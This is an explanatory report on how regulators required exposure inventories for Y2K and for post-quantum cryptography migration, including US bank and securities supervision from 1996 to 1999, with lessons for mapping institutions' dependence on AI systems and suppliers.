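# Lessons from Y2K and post-quantum cryptography for mapping dependence on AI

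## Why authorities ask for an inventory before anything has gone wrong

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way computers stored dates. In the late 1990s governments and bank supervisors made institutions search their systems for it and repair what they found before 1 January 2000. Since 2022 the US government has had its agencies do a similar search for encryption that a large quantum computer could break, so that they can replace it with post-quantum cryptography (PQC). PQC is designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Some authorities now ask for lists of AI systems too.

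After an accident, a regulator can usually see which part failed and order it fixed. Before one, even if the regulator foresees the harm, nobody knows which of an institution's thousands of programs will fail, and the regulator knows less than the institution does. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the largest economies, acknowledged this in *The Year 2000* (1997) when it told its members that only the banks could solve the problem.

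An authority can require each institution to look for the places where it relies on something that may fail or be attacked, and to list them. This list is called an exposure inventory.

### The two-digit year

For decades programmers stored years as two digits, "95" for 1995, because memory and storage were expensive. In 1999, a program calculating the age of a bank loan opened in 1995 gets 99 − 95 = 4 years, which is correct. In 2000 it gets 00 − 95 = −95 years instead of 5. If the program drops the minus sign, the bank's books show the five-year-old loan as 95 years old. Interest, arrears and reminder letters may all depend on that number.

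The Basle Committee also expected errors such as bills that turned into refunds and new files that a computer would treat as the oldest and erase. What a system did with an impossible number depended on its code. *What Every Loan Officer Needs to Know about the Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Golter and Hawry, 1998) describes a factory system that reorders a part every five years. Such a system might print the part's negative age on a list for someone to check, or it might never reorder the part because the calculated age never reaches five. In the second case, the system keeps running and the factory learns of the mistake when the part wears out.

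The repairs were ordinary programming, but finding where to apply them was hard. The US credit union regulator, NCUA (1998), named three: date expansion (rewriting years with four digits), windowing (a rule such as reading 00 to 49 as the 2000s and 50 to 99 as the 1900s) and compression (packing a fuller date into the same space). The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) that many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, and that a single program could run to millions of lines. Any of those lines might use a date, and so might the chip in a telephone exchange or a lift.

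Authorities knew that the Y2K fault existed. According to the Journal of Accountancy (1997), mainframes at banks and insurers had begun to produce errors in the early 1970s whenever a calculation ran past the end of 1999. The programmers knew why and mostly kept quiet. By 1997 it was still unclear where the remaining faults were, how many there were, and which ones mattered.

### What a quantum computer would break

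Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key over a public network. It also lets a phone check that an update came from the software's maker. Each party publishes one number, the public key, and keeps a related number private. Security depends on it being hard to work out the private number from the public one.

In RSA, the older of the two main methods, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can work out the private key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the user adds a fixed point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. Recovering the secret number is called the "discrete logarithm" problem. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes or the secret number at the key sizes now in use.

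In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do both, because both problems contain a hidden repeating pattern. The number 15 gives a small example. When the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is 2, and 7² is 49, which has 48 and 50 on either side. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, and 3 × 5 = 15.

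Once the repeat length is known, the remaining arithmetic is easy for a key of any size. But for an RSA key of 2,048 binary digits, the sequence is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through to find that length. Shor's algorithm puts a quantum computer into a state that covers a huge range of powers at once, then makes the parts of that state interfere so that a measurement gives a number from which the repeat length can be calculated. A version of the same method solves the elliptic-curve problem.

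These two methods, the main kinds of quantum-vulnerable cryptography, are used nearly everywhere. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) list web traffic, encrypted messaging, electronic passports, software updates and remote access to cloud servers among the uses of elliptic curves alone. The team, most of whom work at Google, estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. Earlier estimates were nearly twenty times higher. Nobody has announced a machine near that size, and the estimate assumes error rates of about one in a thousand across the whole device. Still, better algorithms have lowered the estimate without anyone building a bigger computer.

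An attacker can record encrypted data before there is a quantum computer able to decrypt it. An encrypted connection typically uses public-key cryptography only at the start, to agree on a key for the faster cipher that encrypts the rest. Someone who records the whole exchange today can store it until a quantum computer can break the opening step, then recover the key and read the data. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

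The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies warned in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) that attackers could copy the country's most sensitive information while it is encrypted and decrypt it later. The White House cited the same risk in *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) as a reason for its executive order of 22 June. By December 2026 the NSA was asserting that adversaries already collect such data, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because copying traffic leaves the victim no sign of it. But it would be surprising if no intelligence service were copying traffic, since doing so is cheap.

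Digital signatures carry less of this risk. Someone with a quantum computer in 2038 could forge new signatures, but could not affect an update that a phone checked in 2026. The White House deadlines fit that difference. The most sensitive federal systems must change how they agree on keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign by the end of 2031.

### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep long-term secrets have to move first. The rule of thumb that goes by the name of Mosca's inequality turns this into a sum. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years that migration to new cryptography will take, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. If

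*x* + *y* > *z*

then the institution is already late.

Suppose a hospital group must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects the threat in 12 years. Because 10 + 7 is more than 12, some records will be exposed. A record encrypted with the old method just before the migration ends in year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but anyone who kept a copy can read it from year 12. Every other record encrypted with the old method after year 2 is also exposed, for a shorter time. To avoid this, the group would have to finish migrating within 2 years, which it can't do. If its records had to stay secret for only 3 years, the sum would be 10 and the group would have 2 years to spare.

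The least certain term is *z*, the time until a code-breaking machine exists. In *PMMP*, a proposed management process for the migration, von Nethen, Wiesmaier and colleagues (2023) reported that experts generally assumed 20 to 30 years. If *z* is 20, the hospital group is not late. Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* and got much shorter estimates, with a 28 to 49% chance of such a machine within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15. On those numbers, the chance of one within 12 years is close to even. The sample is small, the ranges are wide, and Mosca runs a quantum-security company, so the survey is better evidence that expert opinion has moved than of any particular date.

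An institution can find out the other two terms, but *y* depends on how many systems use the old cryptography, who maintains them, and which suppliers have to move first. Without an inventory, the institution can't estimate *y*, so it can't know whether it is late. That is the best argument for demanding the inventory early, and it holds even for someone who thinks the quantum threat is decades off.

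The same sum applies to Y2K in a simpler form. There was no secret to protect, so *x* was zero. Everybody knew *z*, which was 28 months at the end of August 1997, so only *y* was uncertain.

### The inventory is an early step

GAO's 1997 guide divided the work of a federal agency into five phases.

| Phase | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Explains the problem to executives, gets their backing, appoints a programme manager |
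| Assessment | Identifies its core business areas, lists the systems behind each, sets priorities, starts contingency plans |
| Renovation | Converts, replaces or retires the systems it has chosen |
| Validation | Tests each changed system, alone and together with the systems it exchanges data with |
| Implementation | Puts tested systems into live use, running old and new side by side where necessary |

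The inventory is the twelfth of the guide's 49 numbered steps and one part of the second phase, assessment. Before making the list, an agency was supposed to decide what "compliant" meant, identify its core business areas and judge how badly a failure would hurt each one. Afterward, it was supposed to record each system's owner, its links to other systems and whether its source code still existed, and then rank the systems. Those whose failure would stop the agency's core work were mission-critical and had to be fixed or replaced, while marginal ones could wait.

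Most of the money went to work other than the inventory. GAO expected that testing might use more than half of a programme's resources and take over a year. By the end of August 1997, less than a year before GAO's target for finishing renovation, only half of the 24 departments and major agencies reported that they had completed assessment. The other twelve accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost. GAO later recorded that in April 1998 the White House budget office told agencies to report their progress in a way consistent with GAO's guide, which gave the guide's phases some force beyond advice.

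Organizations can easily skip ranking the systems in an inventory, and then they may waste time on ones that matter little. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, describes senior officers who would accept no risk at all, partly for fear of lawsuits. Auditors thought anything with power needed checking. One unit spent months checking its inventory, including whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant, and headquarters staff spent days answering questions about systems that users could have replaced with pencil and paper. Those hours look wasted, though whether Y2K work as a whole was worth its cost is a separate dispute.

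### What it means to depend on AI

An institution depends on an AI system when one of its functions would stop, slow down or go wrong if that system became unavailable, changed its behaviour or made bad decisions. This has little to do with whether the institution owns the system. Golter and Hawry pictured a firm's Y2K risk as six widening circles: its core applications, its networks and PCs, the data it exchanges with others, equipment with chips inside, its suppliers and customers, and the whole economy. The same picture works well for AI. An insurer might sort claims with a product from a software vendor, which might rent the underlying model from a large AI developer. The insurer would depend on the developer, perhaps without having heard of it, and a list of the insurer's own contracts would show only the vendor.

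The effect of an outage shows how deeply an insurer depends on a system. The outage is a nuisance if staff can sort claims by hand, but if the people who knew how have left, the system is mission-critical, even if the insurer's documents don't classify it that way.

Unlike the two-digit year problem, dependence on AI can involve agents, which are systems that take actions with tools and permissions, beyond answering questions. An agent that can approve refunds or edit customer records is a risk while it is running normally, as well as when it is down. A list of product names would not show this risk, so an AI dependency map here means a record of which functions rely on which AI systems and suppliers, directly or through others, and of what those systems can change. GAO was already asking for much of the information on reliance in 1997, when it told agencies to model the dependency links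 between their business areas, processes and systems, inside and outside the agency.

### Repair, fallback and the regulator's view

People ask for inventories for different reasons, and a list that serves one of them may be nearly useless for another.

The obvious reason is remediation, which means fixing, replacing or retiring whatever the inventory shows to be at risk. An inventory for this purpose needs exact locations and the name of someone who can make each change. It should also mark what nobody can fix, as GAO's guide did for programs whose source code had been lost. Most institutions that use AI are in that position from the start, because a customer can rarely repair a supplier's model. The customer can switch suppliers, take away an agent's permissions or stop using the system, so the inventory has to show how hard each of those would be.

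Fallback means keeping a function going when its system fails, using a written and tested contingency plan. An inventory for this purpose starts from functions, such as paying pensions, and works back to the systems they depend on. The Air Force's Y2K effort moved toward this approach as the deadline neared, partly because of a 1998 GAO guide on continuity planning and partly because repaired systems could still fail. In one test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, systems that had been cleared still produced date errors. The fallback plans were weak too. At one base every squadron and group had its own plan but there was none for the base as a whole, and at some bases nobody could find the plans.

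Regulators want to compare dependencies across institutions, which no single institution can do. The Basle Committee noted that bank supervisors were uniquely placed to know how far each bank had got with its Y2K preparations, and US supervisors sent in examiners to find out. The Committee also worried about shared "utilities", firms that serve the whole banking system, where trouble in one place could quickly spread through the payment chain. This danger is now called provider concentration, when many institutions rely on the same few suppliers, so that one failure reaches them all. Forty banks might each correctly record the same AI developer as a moderate risk with a reasonable backup. If all forty had the same backup developer, only someone holding all forty lists would find out, and only if the banks had named their suppliers consistently enough to compare the lists.

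## How US bank supervisors enforced Y2K preparation, 1996 to 1999

Five federal agencies could compare what US banks had found: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and NCUA. In March 1998 GAO told Congress that they supervised about 22,000 banks, savings institutions ("thrifts") and credit unions, with more than $6 trillion in assets. The agencies coordinated their Y2K work through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body set up in 1979 that sets common examination standards. The council issued the guidance, and each agency sent its own examiners to check whether institutions were following it.

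### From a warning to a timetable

The FFIEC first wrote to chief executives about Y2K in June 1996. NCUA forwarded the letter to credit unions that August as *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's (FFIEC) Statement on the Risks* (1996). The council cited industry estimates that only 30% of institutions were working on the problem. It advised institutions to list every operating system, application and file, mark those with date faults, and decide whether to modify, replace, outsource or drop each one. It recommended that they finish reprogramming by the end of 1998 to leave a full year for testing.

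The letter did not get every organisation to act. By mid-1997 the Federal Reserve had surveyed about 1,000 organisations, including every large US bank. GAO later reported that about 40% of them had not finished even the awareness phase.

In *Year 2000 Project Management Awareness* (1997), dated 5 May, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) adopted the same five phases as GAO's guide and attached dates to them. Institutions had until the end of September 1997 to identify their mission-critical applications and set priorities. Their inventories had to include overseas offices and cover hardware, software, networks, cash machines, links to vendors and customers, and the chips in lifts, vaults and security systems. The council also shortened the time for repairs. It now wanted mission-critical testing well underway by the end of 1998, because it had learned that testing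 the links between institutions could take a year by itself.

The deadlines had clear dates but some vague wording. GAO complained in its March 1998 testimony that phrases such as "well into" and "well underway" were undefined, so examiners would struggle to judge banks consistently. In April the council issued a fuller timetable for testing, and it expected testing to take 50 to 60% of the time, money and staff. Credit unions received a copy with NCUA's *Testing for Year 2000 Readiness* (1998), although NCUA held them to its own dates. The table below adds the council's deadlines for inventories, customers and contingency plans.

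| Deadline | What an institution had to have done |
|---|---|
| 30 September 1997 | Listed its systems and outside dependencies, identified the mission-critical ones, set priorities |
| 30 June 1998 | Written its testing plan and set up a process for checking important customers |
| 1 September 1998 | Begun testing internal mission-critical systems, if it processed its own data |
| 30 September 1998 | Substantially completed its assessment of important customers |
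| 31 December 1998 | Substantially completed testing of internal mission-critical systems |
| 31 March 1999 | Substantially completed testing with its service provider, if it relied on one, and begun tests with other outside parties |
| 30 June 1999 | Finished testing mission-critical systems, put substantially all of them into use, and substantially completed its contingency plans |

"Substantially" was still vague, but an examiner could now check a bank against a specific task on a specific day.

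Under the council's definition, mission-critical systems could also include products bought from vendors and systems that exchanged data with another mission-critical system. To complete its list, a bank therefore had to trace the connections between programs as well as ask each department which ones it considered important.

Banks had to test each repaired program alone, then with the programs connected to it, then with outside parties. They had to do this on a computer that was not handling live accounts. The council listed thirteen dates for banks to test where applicable. One was 9 September 1999, because many programs used 9999 to mark the end of their input. Another was 10 January 2000, the first date to need seven digits. The list also included 29 February 2000, which a program would handle wrongly if its author knew that most century years are not leap years but forgot the exception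 for years divisible by 400.

Examiners judged much of a bank's Y2K testing from its written records. The bank had to document which tests it ran and why it chose them, the results, and its criteria for calling a system ready. It also had to document its plans for fixing and retesting whatever failed, and name the people who approved the testing plan and accepted the results.

### Three ratings

The agencies planned two rounds of on-site examinations and finished the first by 30 June 1998. For the second, FFIEC (1998) set deadlines of 31 December 1998 for suppliers and for banks that did their own programming, and 31 March 1999 for banks that depended on suppliers. After that the FDIC contacted each of its banks every quarter, by visit or by telephone.

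Examiners gave each institution one of three ratings, which FDIC (1998) explained when it published its first results. "Satisfactory" meant that the bank had made acceptable progress in every key phase up to the day of the visit. "Needs improvement" meant that it was late but could correct most of its shortcomings quickly. "Unsatisfactory" meant that management had failed to take the necessary steps.

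| Institutions and date | Satisfactory | Needs improvement | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC-supervised banks, 1 June 1998 | 5,296 (88%) | 695 | 43 |
| FDIC-supervised banks, 31 March 1999 | 5,709 (97.3%) | 144 | 14 |
| All banks and thrifts, 31 March 1999 | about 97% | 313 | 24 |
| All banks and thrifts, 30 June 1999 | 99.1% | 78 | 11 |

The FDIC's second-round figures come from its *Year 2000 Readiness Assessments* (1999), and the industry-wide figures come from American Banker's *Feds Say 99% of Institutions Are Up to Speed on Y2K Switch*. The Federal Reserve's 1,618 institutions started from a better position, with 96% rated satisfactory in the first round.

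The FDIC's chairman, Donna Tanoue, credited the improvement to close supervision of the laggards and to the banks' own efforts. Both probably helped. The ratings cannot show how much each contributed, because examiners supervised every bank and every bank had its own reasons to want working computers in January 2000.

The ratings measured progress against a schedule. The FDIC said in 1998 that a satisfactory rating did not certify a bank as ready. Under the criteria it published in April 1999, a bank could still be rated satisfactory if examiners expected it to finish testing by 30 June. Those criteria finally set a limit on lateness, since a bank that missed the June deadline by more than 30 days would generally be rated unsatisfactory. In August the council announced the 99% figure in a press release headed *Regulators Report That 99% of All Federally Insured Financial Institutions are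 Prepared* (1999). "Prepared" was a stronger word than the FDIC had used a year earlier, but by August examiners had seen far more test results.

Early on, GAO found that the council's standard examination programme had no question on whether a bank had completed each phase, so an examiner could complete the form without learning how far the bank had got. GAO worried that the FDIC and NCUA, which were using or planning to use the programme, would not get an accurate picture. Both agencies then gave their examiners extra guidance, and FDIC officials said they were going back to banks with more detailed questions. But Compliance Action's *Oops! Y2K Snafu* (1999) reported in April that the FDIC's inspector general, its internal auditor, had found that the agency's examinations did not adequately assess how prepared the industry was. The FDIC published its 97.3% figure in the same month.

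Supervisors also had too few people who could judge technical work. In 1998 the Federal Reserve had 73 information-systems examiners, 42 of them part time, or about one for every 22 institutions. GAO found that their Y2K training did not begin until late January 1998, when detailed examinations were well underway. The Federal Reserve borrowed 106 examiners from other specialties and planned to postpone about 300 routine technology examinations. That was probably sensible, but it left some banks' other computer risks unchecked for longer.

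As late as September 1998, GAO noted, the agencies still had to decide what would count as a Y2K failure and which measures they would use against a bank that was not going to be ready in time.

### Examining the suppliers

In March 1998 guidance, the council wrote that nearly all US financial institutions relied on outside firms for mission-critical systems. Credit unions received the guidance with NCUA's *Service Provider and Software Vendor Year 2000 Readiness* (1998). Some institutions used service providers, which process a bank's data on their own computers, and others bought software and ran it themselves. If every client had investigated its suppliers separately, the suppliers would have answered the same questions thousands of times, and a small bank would have had little power to insist on an answer.

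The agencies examined the service providers and promised to pass the results to the banks that used those providers. Software vendors, however, could refuse to be examined or to let the agencies release the results. In October 1998 the council sent banks its *List of Service Providers and Software Vendors Examined for Year 2000 Readiness* (1998), and clients could ask their regulator for the report on a supplier or product they used. Banks and suppliers were not allowed to disclose the ratings, as FFIEC (1998) had reminded them in August. The reports went to existing clients, so a bank looking for a replacement supplier presumably could not get them.

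Two of the five agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), at first lacked the legal power to examine the vendors their institutions depended on. The Office of Thrift Supervision told Congress that this gap had at times caused problems. NCUA was able to review ten large vendors only because they agreed to it in return for confidentiality. Congress gave both agencies the power in March 1998, in the *Examination Parity and Year 2000 Readiness for Financial Institutions Act* (1998). NCUA's power expired at the end of 2001, according to Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 1786a*.

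The ten vendors served about 55% of federally insured credit unions, or roughly 6,000. Ten shared examinations therefore replaced reviews that thousands of credit unions would otherwise have had to attempt separately, often with no technical staff. The confidentiality agreements reduced the benefit, since NCUA could tell those credit unions only that it had rated the vendors satisfactory and that the vendors were on an acceptable timeline.

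Shared testing also saved work. In proxy testing, a service provider tested with a representative sample of its clients and gave the results to every other client using the same service on the same platform. In August 1998 the council extended this to some software products. It also encouraged banks to join trade association tests, which it thought could cost them less, though it gave no figure for the saving. Each bank still had to decide whether the results applied to it and test whatever it controlled.

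The institutions still behind in mid-1999 were mostly small, which suggests that help with suppliers had limited effect. Institutions rated satisfactory averaged $630 million in assets, compared with $152 million for those that needed improvement and $47 million for those rated unsatisfactory. In *Lessons Learned from the Year 2000 Project* (2000), the FFIEC concluded that many institutions had found substantial risks in their dealings with suppliers that they had not been measuring or controlling.

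### The Georgia order and later enforcement

On 17 November 1997 the Federal Reserve (1997) announced its first enforcement action over Y2K, a cease-and-desist order against Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation of Eatonton, Georgia. Such orders are legally binding and require a firm to stop unsafe practices and correct them. The FDIC and Georgia's banking commissioner issued similar orders against the group's three banks. The group was small, with $209 million in assets, according to American Banker's *Government Gets Tough with Bank on Year 2000*.

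The FDIC's *Order to Cease and Desist* (1997) lists sixteen faults at one of the banks, Farmers and Merchants Bank, and only one of them concerns dates after 1999. The others include unreliable computers, software that its maker no longer supported, too few trained staff and no proper disaster recovery plan. The first Y2K case was therefore mainly about a bank's poor control of its computers in general. This may explain why the supervisors chose it, and it may also mean that a bank with good systems and a slow Y2K project faced less risk of enforcement.

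The FDIC gave the bank 30 days to appoint a qualified information systems officer, adopt a Y2K plan and have a working backup system. It had until the end of 1997 to replace its mainframe. Within 60 days it had to produce a written inventory of its hardware, software, data files and telecommunications, and of every dependency between its systems and those of its vendors, service providers and customers. It also had to assess any firm its service provider relied on, even though the bank had no contract with those firms. Repairs were due within 270 days and testing by the end of 1998. The bank had until 1 July 1999 to replace any system it could not prove compliant. Its directors had to review the main steps and record the review in their minutes.

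The bank consented to the order without admitting the charges. Its executive vice president, Joe Hudson, told American Banker that the regulators wanted to "send a message" and that a new system was already running. Others in the industry seem to have taken the order as a warning. In American Banker's *Regulators' Crackdown on a Year 2000 Laggard*, the vice president who ran First Chicago NBD's Y2K programme predicted a "wake-up call effect".

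Most enforcement was less severe than this. NCUA (1997) required credit unions that were not in compliance to sign formal agreements with their examiners before the end of 1997. It reported 4,862 such agreements, covering about four in ten credit unions, all of which were behind on at least one activity in the awareness or assessment phase. The Federal Reserve sent its lagging institutions letters requiring corrective action and monthly progress reports.

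In October 1998 the agencies made it easier to punish a bank for Y2K failings alone by issuing Y2K standards under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. OCC (1998) set out the standards for national banks. According to Mondaq's *Year 2000 Bank Examinations*, a bank that fell short might have to submit a compliance plan acceptable to its regulator. The same article reported a cease-and-desist order of 14 December 1998 against Zia New Mexico Bank, in Tucumcari, one of two state banks the Federal Reserve had recently acted against. By April 1999 the FDIC was telling banks that it would generally seek a formal order against any institution rated below satisfactory. It could also fine such institutions, refuse their applications, lower their management rating and charge them more for deposit insurance.

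In August 1999, FDIC officials said that all 89 banks and thrifts then rated below satisfactory were under enforcement actions. The total number of actions since 1997 must have been higher, because some orders had already ended. The Federal Reserve lifted its actions against Putnam-Greene and Community Capital, a South Carolina company, on the day of the FDIC announcement.

### Borrowers and backup plans

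A bank whose own computers worked could still lose money if computer failures left a large borrower unable to repay. In May 1997 the FFIEC told banks to assess their large corporate customers periodically, and suggested writing Y2K compliance into loan agreements. The March 1998 guidance supplied sample questionnaires and extended the checks to large depositors, who might withdraw their money, and to trading partners, who might fail to pay. Banks had to have an assessment process in place by 30 June 1998 and substantially complete the assessments by 30 September. In this way the supervisors reached companies they had no authority over, because those companies would find it harder to ignore a lender than a bank regulator.

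A bank could lose its satisfactory rating if its Y2K assessments of its customers were incomplete. These assessments were hard to do well, because a loan officer with a questionnaire had few ways to check the answers.

The council asked for two kinds of contingency plan. One covered late suppliers and repairs. For each mission-critical service or product, a bank had to set a "trigger date", the last day it could switch to something else in time. If a vendor had not committed to a fix by then, the bank had to pursue an alternative and report the difficulty to its regulator. The other covered keeping the business running if a system failed despite the repairs. Banks had to have these plans substantially complete by 30 June 1999, along with a method for testing them.

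The council issued detailed guidance on contingency plans in May 1998, but GAO thought banks had needed it by about mid-1997. Before then, one regulator's examiners found community banks that had written no plans because they were waiting for the guidance. The banks had a reasonable excuse, since the council had already told them that instructions were coming.

### Extra cash and emergency loans

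The Federal Reserve also prepared for customers who might withdraw their money regardless of the ratings. It raised the currency held in government vaults from the usual $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Computerworld's *Y2K* (2000). In the last quarter of 1999 it sent about $80 billion to banks, thrifts and credit unions, compared with $23 billion a year earlier. Some of that may have been for holiday shopping, officials said in Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch* (2000). Few people made large withdrawals over the New Year weekend.

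The other worry was that banks would stop lending to each other. Early in 1999, many firms in the money markets said they would cut back their trading and lending around the new year, which could leave a sound bank short of funds. According to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's case study *United States*, the Federal Reserve responded with a Special Liquidity Facility, open from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. Any bank in sound condition could borrow against collateral at 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target for overnight rates. That rate was high enough that most banks would try other lenders first. The Federal Reserve required proof that they had done so for its ordinary short-term loans, but not for loans from this facility. Its officials expected to lend to small banks in particular, because markets might see them as less prepared.

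Banks borrowed little from the Federal Reserve's special Y2K lending facility, with the daily total peaking at $1.2 billion on 30 December. Large banks did some of the borrowing to take advantage of higher market rates on days when funds were scarce. Over the New Year weekend, fewer than a dozen banks asked for special loans, while about 60 credit unions turned to NCUA's own lending facility, American Banker's *Fed Recalls Extra Y2K Cash* reported. A companion scheme sold securities dealers options on short-term funding, but none of the dealers exercised them, the Yale Program on Financial Stability found. New York Federal Reserve sources credited the announcement of the lending facility with calming the markets. That is plausible, since a backstop can work without anyone using it, but borrowing would have been just as low if there had been no panic to prevent.

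## Y2K reporting by securities firms, listed companies and federal agencies

Bank supervisors sent examiners into every bank to check readiness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, relied more on written reports. In a July report to Congress, the SEC (1999) said it oversaw about 8,300 broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves), 8,000 investment advisers and 5,000 investment companies. It also set disclosure rules for more than 9,000 companies with publicly traded shares. Securities firms had to send the SEC a form about their Y2K work, and listed companies had to tell their shareholders about theirs. Federal agencies reported to the White House budget office, and a congressman used their reports to give them letter grades.

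### Form BD-Y2K

Until 1998 the SEC had only patchy information about brokers' Y2K preparations. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange, which supervised their own members, had run surveys, but some members never replied and others sent incomplete answers. The SEC's *Reports to be Made by Certain Brokers and Dealers* (1998) required firms to file a form called BD-Y2K by 31 August 1998 and again by 30 April 1999.

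Part I was a checklist. Part II was a written account of what the firm had done, who was doing the work, what testing had found and what would happen if a system failed. Firms with a net capital requirement (the cushion of liquid assets a broker must keep) of at least $5,000 filed Part I, and those with a requirement of at least $100,000 filed both parts.

The SEC first proposed to exempt firms below the $100,000 threshold, about 5,600 of the 7,800 registered. The NASD and others objected that many of these firms handled thousands of trades a day. The tick-box part was the compromise, and the SEC expected it to take two hours, compared with 35 for the written part. It estimated the industry's total cost for both rounds at $17.8 million.

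The firms also changed what the SEC asked for. The SEC had proposed that they report the number and nature of all faults found in testing. The Securities Industry Association (SIA), their trade group, replied that programmers find and fix faults every hour and that a fix often exposes another fault, so any count would be out of date by the time the SEC received it. The SEC then required firms to report only material faults still unresolved on the reporting date.

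The SEC wanted an independent accountant to attest that each large firm had a reasonable basis for its Y2K claims. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants objected that there were no established criteria for judging a Y2K project, so two accountants could check different things and reach the same favorable conclusion. It also feared that readers would rely too heavily on the result. It proposed instead that every accountant carry out and report on a fixed list of procedures, and the SEC adopted this approach for the 1999 filing. The procedures made the reports easier to compare, but the SEC acknowledged that they gave no assurance that a firm would be ready.

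Most of those who commented on whether to publish the reports wanted them kept private. The SEC published them anyway, so that a broker could read a trading partner's report, ask for more assurance, and stop dealing with the partner if the partner gave none. From February 1999, anyone could search the reports on the SEC's website.

In the first round, a third of brokers said they had finished the work on their mission-critical systems, and another third said they were no more than half done. In the second, among a selection of large firms, 56% had finished and none was less than half done. The two rounds covered different groups of firms, so comparing them doesn't show how much progress the industry made between them. A later fact sheet from the SEC (1999) reported that 86% of all broker-dealers had nearly completed their Y2K plans by April 1999. The firms reported all of these numbers themselves.

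The forms were probably more useful for choosing which firms to examine. Staff checked them for warning signs, such as a firm that had no inventory of its systems or whose written account contradicted the boxes it had ticked. On this basis, they recommended special examinations for 40 of 176 transfer agents, the firms that keep records of who owns a company's shares. The NASD followed up its own members' forms with more than 254 telephone interviews and 30 visits.

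Tick-box answers could also understate how much firms had prepared. Investment advisers filed a similar form in December 1998, and about 40% said they had no contingency plan. The SEC's staff later heard that some small advisers had answered "no" despite taking significant steps to prepare, and warned that the true percentage might be different. It is harder to explain away the worrying result that, with a year to go, 12% of advisers had not determined which of their mission-critical systems were faulty.

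### Fines for not filing

On 20 October 1998 the SEC (1998) announced its first Y2K enforcement cases, against 37 brokerage firms that had failed to file all or part of the form. Nineteen settled at once for a total of $235,000. A small firm that had not filed Part I paid $5,000, a larger one that had left out Part II paid $15,000, and a larger one that had filed nothing paid $25,000. The same day, the NASD brought 59 more cases for late filing. The SEC later charged nine transfer agents and eight investment advisers for the same kind of failure.

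None of these cases depended on whether the firm's computers worked. A missing form is easy to prove, whereas the bank supervisors' order in Georgia had relied on examiners' findings about the bank's systems. InvestmentNews' *FED COMPUTER RULES MAY PUNCH LITTLE GUYS* described most of the 96 firms as tiny brokerages. It reported that one of them, Allegheny, was fined $5,000, about a quarter of the annual income of a Mr Hinzman at the firm. He said he had asked the SEC for help with the questions and got none.

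On-time filing improved significantly in April 1999, and the SEC thought the cases might have been the reason. That seems likely, though the firms had also been through the process once by then.

### Six weekends of simulated trading

A securities trade passes through several firms' computers before the buyer has the shares and the seller has the money, so a broker could repair all its own systems and still fail to complete a trade. The SIA therefore ran an industry-wide test in March and April 1999. Almost 400 brokerage firms, mutual funds and service bureaus took part, along with the exchanges and the clearing agencies that settle trades. NASD's *Notice to Members 99-13* (1999) made testing mandatory for selected clearing firms, market makers and government securities firms.

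On the first four weekends, the firms set their computers to 29, 30 and 31 December 1999 and then to 3 January 2000, the first business day of the year. They followed scripts that took made-up orders from entry to settlement, often exchanging data with a partner firm, and compared each result with the expected one. They focused on mutual funds on the fifth weekend and on the expiry of options on the sixth.

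The SEC (1999) reported that more than 97% of almost 260,000 expected results were correct. Of the 6,868 that were not, the vast majority failed for reasons unrelated to dates, such as typing mistakes. The testers found four Y2K errors, which affected about 0.02% of the results, or roughly fifty. Some reports showed the year 1900, according to ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999). The firms fixed all four errors, none of which had appeared on the simulated 3 January.

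This test gave better evidence than a checklist, because a firm could not pass by describing its plans. It cost more than $100 million to run, out of the roughly $5 billion that the SEC said the industry spent on Y2K preparations. It covered the firms most likely to be ready, while smaller brokers mostly tested only their data links with the exchanges and clearing agencies. The test scripts could not include every kind of trade, and the SEC's staff told Congress that no amount of testing would find every fault.

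### The power to stop a firm trading

In July 1999 the SEC adopted rules that could close a securities firm before 2000 if its computers were not ready for the date change. *Year 2000 Operational Capability Requirements for Registered Broker-Dealers and Transfer Agents* (SEC, 1999) gave firms until 31 August to make their mission-critical systems ready. A firm that missed this deadline had to notify the SEC and stop doing business unless its chief executive certified that it would fix the problem by 15 November. Firms still not ready on 15 November had to refuse new business and wind down by 1 December, which left about two weeks to move their customers elsewhere.

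Under the rule, a firm had a material problem if a mission-critical system misread a date in 1999 or 2000 and the error impaired such a system or was likely to. The SEC would presume a problem, without having to observe an error, if the firm had no written procedures for finding and fixing date faults or had not tested its systems. This moved the burden of proof to the firm and attached consequences to the earlier paperwork, which the form alone had not done.

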